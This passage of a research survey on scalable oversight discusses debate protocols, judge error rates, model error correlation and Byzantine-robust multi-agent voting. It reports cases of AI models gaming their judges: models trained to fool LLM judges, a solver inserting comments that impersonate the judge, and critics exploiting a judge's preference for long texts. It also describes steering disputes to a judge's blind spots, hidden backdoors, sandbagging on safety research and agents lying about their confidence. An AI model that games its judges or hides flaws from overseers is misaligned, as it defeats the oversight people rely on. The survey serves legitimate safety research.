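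### Errors that liars can look for

A judge that is right 99 percent of the time gives little protection against liars who know where it errs. If the judge always misreads the same 100 of a contract's 10,000 clauses, a liar can steer the dispute to one of them and eliminate the honest agent in its first match, however often the judge reconsiders.

The weakest assumption is that the judge's 1 percent error rate applies to every question it receives. If it did, the honest agent would survive the six-match bracket at least 94 percent of the time, even if the errors were not independent, because six 1 percent chances of error add up to at most 6 percent. But if liars can steer one match in ten to a clause that the judge misreads, the honest agent's chance of surviving falls to 53 percent in the bracket and about 0.1 percent over 63 matches, even if the judge makes no other errors.

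Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a debate that allows for such errors. It assumes that the human judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. One debater, Alice, defends a statement and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob chooses a rule that picks out at most a fraction ε of all questions, and he may change the human's answers to those questions however he likes. He can use this to correct the human's mistakes if he is honest, or to create new ones if he is dishonest. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument survives every such set of changes.

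With 10,000 clauses and ε = 1 percent, Bob can change 100 answers. If 5,200 clauses favour the buyer, at least 5,100 answers will still be in the buyer's favour, so Bob can't overturn the claim that at least half of the clauses favour the buyer. But he can always overturn the claim that every clause is fair, even when it is true, because changing one answer is enough.

Bob's rule may be too large to write down, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob instead. The judge restores the copy before each question and asks whether it rejects that question. The judge also tests the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy before the debate begins.

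It is harder to decide which questions the error rate ε refers to. Humans may be wrong on only 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, but skilled debaters can lead them to strange questions that fall almost entirely within that 1 percent. UK AISI's safety case requires good human input, so that input must cover the questions that reach the judge.

Commenters on Irving's post raised two further objections. The first was that nobody can measure ε by experiment on questions whose true answers are unknown. A reply suggested having larger teams of experts re-examine a sample of questions, or raising ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lowering it a little. The second was that Bob may be able to change every answer that matters to a narrow question, because they answer only a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Bob could do this with a backdoor in one file out of 4,000,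 because one answer decides the result and ε = 1 percent lets him change 40.

The problem remains open. A month after Irving's post, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed systematic human error among the problems that prover-estimator debate leaves for future protocols to solve. Choosing at random which part the judge checks, as in Li and colleagues' protocol, gives partial protection because the liar can't control what the judge sees. In the earlier example, the defender lied about 100 of 400 papers, and the judge had a 1 in 4 chance of checking one of them. If the judge misjudges half of those 100, the chance of exposing the lie falls to 1 in 8.

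Adversarial agents can learn through training to exploit a judge's errors without knowing them in advance. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when another model accepted their answers. In one pairing, a judge with three billion parameters accepted 57 percent of answers to new problems before training and 91 percent afterwards, while the share of correct answers fell from 33 to 25 percent. A judge with seven billion parameters was harder to fool, but the share of wrong answers that it accepted during training still rose from 16 to 47 percent. It accepted one solution that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. Measuring the judge's error rate only before training would have badly understated the risk.

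*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that mistakes by AI systems that do research will be concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to notice them.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that errors among judges that are copies of one model had a correlation ρ of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the standard formula, n votes with correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, so seven Qwen3 votes are equivalent to little more than one, and seven MiniMax votes to about 1.4. Juries that mixed models from different families also did worse than expected if their errors were independent.

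### How little the judge has to read

The judge's time is a second limit, although a single dispute takes little of it. In a protocol from *Debate is efficient with your time*, as in doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a wrong step. The judge reads that step's number, its result and its two inputs. For a computation of 2⁴⁰ operations, the step number takes 40 bits and the other three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 43 bits.

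No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the values of the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2^k positions across all possible inputs. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must be able to reach every position, so k must be at least 20. Choosing positions at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits if the judge may be wrong a third of the time.

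These counts assume two debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who reads correctly. Because the judge reads so little, there is no redundancy to correct an error, and one mistake about one operation can reverse the verdict. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, since an expert may need an hour to answer a one-bit question such as "Is this clause fair?"

A larger pool takes longer to judge. If each final decision takes an expert ten minutes, judging 64 agents with different answers takes ten and a half hours, and judging 10,000 takes about 208 eight-hour working days. A bracket doesn't reduce the total, because each match still removes only one agent. An expert who hurries will make more mistakes. If the error rate rises from 1 to 5 percent, the honest agent's chance of surviving among 64 falls to 74 percent in a bracket, and to 4 percent if it has to win all 63 matches.

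If a substantial share of the pool is honest, the judge can save time by drawing a small random group, as with the committees described earlier. With 3,000 honest agents among 10,000, a group of 20 almost always includes an honest one and leaves at most 19 disputes to settle. If only one agent is honest, the judge can't leave anyone out. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists as an open problem whether a third debater could reduce how much the judge has to read.

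### Experiments with weak judges

In most debate experiments, strong models argue and a weaker model or a person decides. The common baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two influential studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues let the judge see all the information and found that debate helped little or not at all.

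Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The judge's score measured how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and had no clear effect in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so further rounds would have taken up the judge's time for little gain.

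People gained more from debate than most AI judges did in the experiments of Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements about little-known technologies, one true and one false. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it near 50. Results for AI judges without an assigned belief varied:

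| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also tried juries. When people voted separately and confident votes counted more, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Debate did not reliably help juries of AI judges, and juries of seven did no better than juries of three. Forcing three copies of one model to agree lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 percent.

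Human judges may also lose some of their advantage as models improve. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't.

A small amount of checking can make a judge worse. In an experiment with Llama models, two debaters argued about invented countries whose descriptions only they could read. The judge could ask another model whether the description supported a given statement. When the judge was as large as the debaters, the dishonest debater won 1.9 percent of debates with no questions allowed, about 9 percent with one or two, 5.3 percent with five and none with twenty, although the last figure comes from only 39 debates. Sometimes the judge asked about a slightly inexact statement by the honest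 debater and held the answer "no" against that debater. At other times it confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's conclusion. Procedures that narrow a dispute to one contradiction avoid the second mistake, because the judge's only question decides the dispute.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied debaters that train against the same judge for a long time. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems and earned rewards for convincing a weaker one, which acted as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6 percent. When a critic was rewarded for opposing the solver, the judge remained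 reliable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for training on the true answers.

The critic also exploited a weakness in the judge, which favoured long texts. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Limiting its objections to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

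None of these studies tested more than two arguing agents, or a majority of liars working together. In the nearest case, Kenton and colleagues instructed both the solver and the critic to mislead a weakened judge. Training still raised the solver's accuracy to about the usual peak, although the judge became less reliable. But the rewards set the solver and critic against each other, so they had no reason to collude.

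If each match in a 64-agent knockout bracket were like one of Carro and colleagues' debates, a judge who is right 57.6 percent of the time would let the honest agent win all six of its matches only 4 percent of the time. Picking an agent at random would succeed 1.6 percent of the time. With GPT-5.2's accuracy of 90.4 percent, the honest agent would win the bracket 55 percent of the time, provided that liars cannot steer the matches towards questions the judge gets wrong.

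## Whether a real pool contains an independent honest agent

Even a judge who never makes a mistake cannot guarantee a correct answer if no agent in the pool defends the truth. Expulsion games, refereed delegation and debates between pairs of agents all need at least one agent that is honest on the question being judged. How much adding agents raises the chance of having one depends on why agents fail.

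Suppose every agent is a copy of one model. On 95 percent of questions, each copy errs independently with probability 30 percent. On the other 5 percent, a flaw in the model makes every copy wrong. A single agent is then wrong 33.5 percent of the time. Three copies are all wrong 7.6 percent of the time, and ten copies about 5 percent. Adding copies protects the judge only against the independent errors, so however many there are, the judge has no honest agent on the 5 percent of questions affected by the flaw.

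He and Yu (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Honest Quorum Problem*. If a hidden event makes every copy approve the same wrong step, and the copies' approvals are enough to pass it, a wrong verdict is at least as likely as that event. Agents that don't share weights can also fail together. He and Yu list training data, prompts, search sources, tools, evidence and providers' infrastructure as possible common causes. For example, ten different models that read the same forged security log may all miss the same break-in.

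### A list of sets instead of a number

A bound of "at most t of n" treats every group of t agents as equally able to fail together. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, replaced the number with a list of sets of agents that may all be faulty at once. The agents that are actually faulty always fit inside one of these sets. Hirt and Maurer (2000), in *Player Simulation and General Adversary Structures in Perfect Multiparty Computation*, used such lists for computations on private data. They proved that if adversarial agents only share what they see, peers can compute anything with perfect security exactly when no two sets on the list together cover the whole pool. If those agents may also break the rules, the condition is that no three sets together cover it.

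The thresholds for a pool with a trusted judge and a deadline translate in the same way. For a judge who can check nothing, n > 2t becomes the condition that no two sets on the list together cover the pool. The judge can then pick the one answer whose opponents all fit inside a single set. If two sets did cover the pool, the agents in one could say "clean" and the rest "backdoor", and either side could be lying. For a judge who can check evidence of a backdoor, n > t becomes the condition that no single set contains the whole pool.

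Suppose agents 1 to 6 run model A, agents 7 and 8 run model B, and agents 9 and 10 run model C, and that at most one model is untrustworthy. The possible sets of lying agents are then {1–6}, {7, 8} and {9, 10}. Up to six of the ten agents may lie, so a simple majority vote could fail. But no two of these sets together cover the pool, so the judge can give each model one vote and follow the majority of the three.

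Now suppose B and C learned from the same flawed data and may fail together. The list becomes {1–6} and {7–10}, which now cover the pool. If A says "clean" and the other two report a backdoor, a judge who can check nothing can only guess at random. The largest possible number of liars is six in both cases, so t does not distinguish them.

One agent running an unrelated fourth model would break this tie, provided that still only one set can fail at a time, but a thousand more copies of A would not. A judge who can check evidence doesn't need the fourth model, because either A or the other two are honest. That judge loses this assurance only if all three models share a blind spot for this kind of backdoor, because the list then includes {1–10} and the pool may contain no honest agent.

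If copies of a model differ only in random errors, the list also lets the judge question a few copies of each model instead of the whole pool. But it is hard to know what belongs on the list.

### How often different models fail together

Company names are a poor guide to whether two models err independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues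 knew of no public link between the two, so anyone grouping models by public information would have put them in separate sets.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They measure similarity by how much models agree beyond chance. Two models that are each right on 90 percent of four-option questions would agree about 81.3 percent of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 90 percent of the time, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46, where 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement.

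Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for differences in accuracy. If the judge of a pool is itself an AI model, it belongs on the list with the agents, because a judge with the same blind spot as the liars will accept their false answer.

Later measurements have mostly found strong dependence between models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. By the same formula as for panels of judges, 30 such models are worth 1.65 independent ones. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software were worth about 1.6 independent ones.

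If every two models have a correlation of ρ, any number of them is worth at most 1/ρ independent models, or 1.7 when ρ is 0.59. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for panels of AI judges. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves, for one standard statistical model of correlated errors, that even the best way of combining any number of answers leaves some error.

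These results concern votes and averages. A judge who can settle disputes needs only one honest agent, and a correlation reveals surprisingly little about whether there is one. Suppose each of ten agents is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Two quite different situations fit this description:

- On 5.3 percent of questions, a shared flaw misleads everyone. On the rest, each agent errs independently 5 percent of the time.
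- On 18.2 percent of questions, which are hard, each agent errs independently 55 percent of the time. On the rest, nobody errs.

All ten agents are wrong on 5.3 percent of questions if they share a flaw, but on only 0.05 percent if some questions are just hard. Adding agents helps with hard questions but not with a shared flaw. He and Yu similarly note that agents in a quorum can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but very different chances of a mass failure.

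A better method is to count the items that every model gets wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled about 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them (5.1 percent). Independent errors would have produced less than one such item. On those 51 items, the pool contained no honest agent for a judge to find.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of its 15 models chose the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, compared with 84.3 percent for a majority vote and 90.5 percent for the best single model. The 98.4 percent figure probably overstates how often the judge could have found the truth. If the questions had four options, 15 agents guessing at random would include the right answer 98.7 percent of the time, and an agent that is right by luck can't defend its answer in a dispute.

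Independence may also depend on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. With so few tasks, the true figure for Claude and Gemini could be as high as about 0.36. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), versions of the same two models forecast real events, and their errors had a correlation of 0.74. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, since forecasters who all give an event a 60 percent chance all make the same error when it doesn't happen. Still, a judge who picked Claude and Gemini for their independence on one kind of task might not get it on another.

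All these studies measured mistakes, so they don't show how often different models would deliberately lie about the same question. That could happen more or less often than they make the same mistake.

### Cheating that spreads and failures that depend on the subject

Agents that start out independent can influence one another. Suppose each of ten agents would cheat on a task with probability 2 percent when working alone, but 90 percent after seeing the judge accept a teammate's cheat. If the agents work separately, the chance that all ten cheat is about one in 10¹⁷. If they work one after another and each sees what the judge has accepted so far, the chance rises to about one in 130.

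If agents can influence one another like this, the judge should collect every agent's answer before any agent sees another's, and keep its rulings private until the end. Separating the agents helps even when they have no plan to collude.

A model can also be reliable in general but fail on one subject, for example by quietly doing worse work on programs for safety research. Every copy is likely to share this tendency, so a pool of 10,000 copies may have no agent that does its best on that subject.

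A judge therefore can't rely on an agent's record in other subjects. Random checks of ordinary coding work would miss the problem. The judge would be more likely to find it by giving the agent pairs of equally hard tasks that differ only in subject.

### Agents that follow the rules and approve a wrong step

He and Yu describe several agents that review a request to give an account write access to a live system. Every agent receives the same evidence, signs one vote and replies on time. Enough of them approve the request, but the change breaks a security boundary. He and Yu call this the Honest Quorum Problem, where "honest" means only that the agents follow the voting rules. For a judge who wants the truth, such agents count towards t.

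Their model separates three numbers. Up to f agents may break the rules in any way. Up to e of the others may approve the same wrong step, and up to u of the others may fail to support a correct one, for example by rejecting it or replying too late. The limits e and u hold except with a small chosen probability. If the system acts on q approvals, it needs

q > f + e to keep wrong steps out, and
q ≤ n − f − u to let correct steps through.

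A value of q can satisfy both conditions only if n > 2f + e + u. This is the earlier tradeoff between soundness and guaranteed output, with f + e agents that might support a false claim and f + u that might withhold support from a true one. He and Yu also require any two groups of q agents to share more than f members, so that the pool cannot approve two conflicting steps. That requirement is unnecessary when a trusted judge announces one verdict.

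In an invented example with seven agents and f = 1, He and Yu assume that seven copies of one model have e = 5 and u = 2. Safety would then require more than six approvals, but the system could count on only four, so no rule works. For agents from three model families, they assume e = 2 and u = 1. Peers then need exactly five approvals, while a trusted judge could accept either four or five. The example shows why diversity matters, but He and Yu ran no experiment to measure how much it lowers e.

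Measuring e is difficult because mass failures may be rare. If a judge tests a pool on 300 random questions and the agents never all fail together, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million questions. As with the judge's own errors, an average rate gives little protection if an adversary can choose the question. He and Yu recommend repeating the measurements whenever a model or its tools change.

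They also prove that counting approvals cannot guarantee a correct verdict without further support, such as a trusted verifier, independent evidence or a limit on how many agents will approve the same wrong step. A judge who can check a disputed step provides that support, but still needs someone to dispute the step.

### Experiments with a faulty majority

One experiment seems to show that a pool can reach the right answer when six of its seven agents are faulty. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed CP-WBFT, a method that gives more weight to confident agents. Each agent answers a question, receives a confidence score between 0 and 1, and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's score is higher. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence.

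The method has two versions. In one, the agents state their own confidence. In the other, a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal activity, after training on answers that Zheng and colleagues had marked right or wrong. They tested both versions on school mathematics and on judging which requests are safe to answer, with seven ways of connecting the agents:

| Task | Source of confidence | Agents right at the start | Group answer right |
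|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Agents' own statements | 59–70% | 90–100% |
| Safety | Agents' own statements | 17–31% | 20–40% |
| Mathematics | Internal activity | 14% | 100% |
| Safety | Internal activity | 14% | 100% |

The six "malicious" agents were weaker models with the same helpful instructions as the honest agent. In the tests where agents stated their own confidence, the weaker agents were GPT-3.5-turbo and the honest one was GPT-4o-mini. The other tests used one version of Llama for the weaker agents and another for the honest one. The weaker agents did not try to mislead anyone or coordinate their answers.

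Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, and they chose questions on which the stronger model did well and the weaker one did badly. In the tests with internal activity, the honest agent was always right at the start and the other six were always wrong, so the 14 percent is one agent in seven. Even if the questions were a random sample, ten correct answers out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of 74 percent.

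The mathematics result with stated confidence is weaker than it looks. If at least 59 percent of all the agents' first answers were right, the six faulty agents must have been right more than half the time, so the pool did not usually contain a wrong majority. It did on the safety questions, where stated confidence barely helped.

The results with internal activity are more interesting, because six agents were wrong each time and the classifier still picked out the one that was right. A judge who runs the models could calculate these scores without asking the agents. But the classifier learned from the mistakes of models that were trying to answer correctly, and Zheng and colleagues did not test it on models that knew the answer and lied.

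Honest reports of confidence can help a group of weak agents. Under the classical jury theorem, a large enough majority vote is almost certainly right if voters err independently and are right more often than not. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves a version in which agents learn from feedback how reliable they are, and those with too little confidence abstain. The proof assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which the measurements above make doubtful for language models. A liar also has no reason to abstain.

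*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* criticizes CP-WBFT for trusting the confidence that faulty agents report, and tests what happens when one of them lies about it. The test pool has four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that repeats a weak model's answers and claims a confidence of 1. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, about 61 percent of the agents' first answers were right. After the agents exchanged answers using CP-WBFT, the majority answer was wrong on every problem in all three networks tested, so the single adversary did more damage than Zheng and colleagues' six weak agents.

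In the paper's own method, each agent scores the other agents' answers itself and ignores up to three of the lowest-scoring neighbours. With the same pool, the majority answer was right on 77 to 83 percent of the AIME problems. In a harder test, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries on problems from HMMT, another mathematics competition. The new method got 93 percent of the problems right, while CP-WBFT got 10 percent. But the four honest agents had solved every problem before they consulted anyone, so a judge could have taken a majority vote of the first answers and been right every time.

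In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), the adversaries work together, but they follow a fixed script. Some agents answer a question and others mark the answers on five criteria. Dishonest agents insert advertisements and change numbers in their answers, and dishonest markers give these answers full marks and all honest answers zero. The system combines the marks with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the markers' scores. For a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest markers give an honest answer 80, 85 and 90 and two dishonest markers give it 0, the median is 80, while the average is 51.

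This method assumes that most markers are honest, but it can fail even when they are. In a test on one question with eight honest markers, it chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest markers, but chose the dishonest agent's answer with seven. When markers score five criteria at once, seven identical sets of marks can outweigh eight that scatter in different directions. An ordinary median of the total marks would have resisted this attack, because every honest marker gave the two best answers at least 66 out of 100 and none gave the dishonest answer more than 39.
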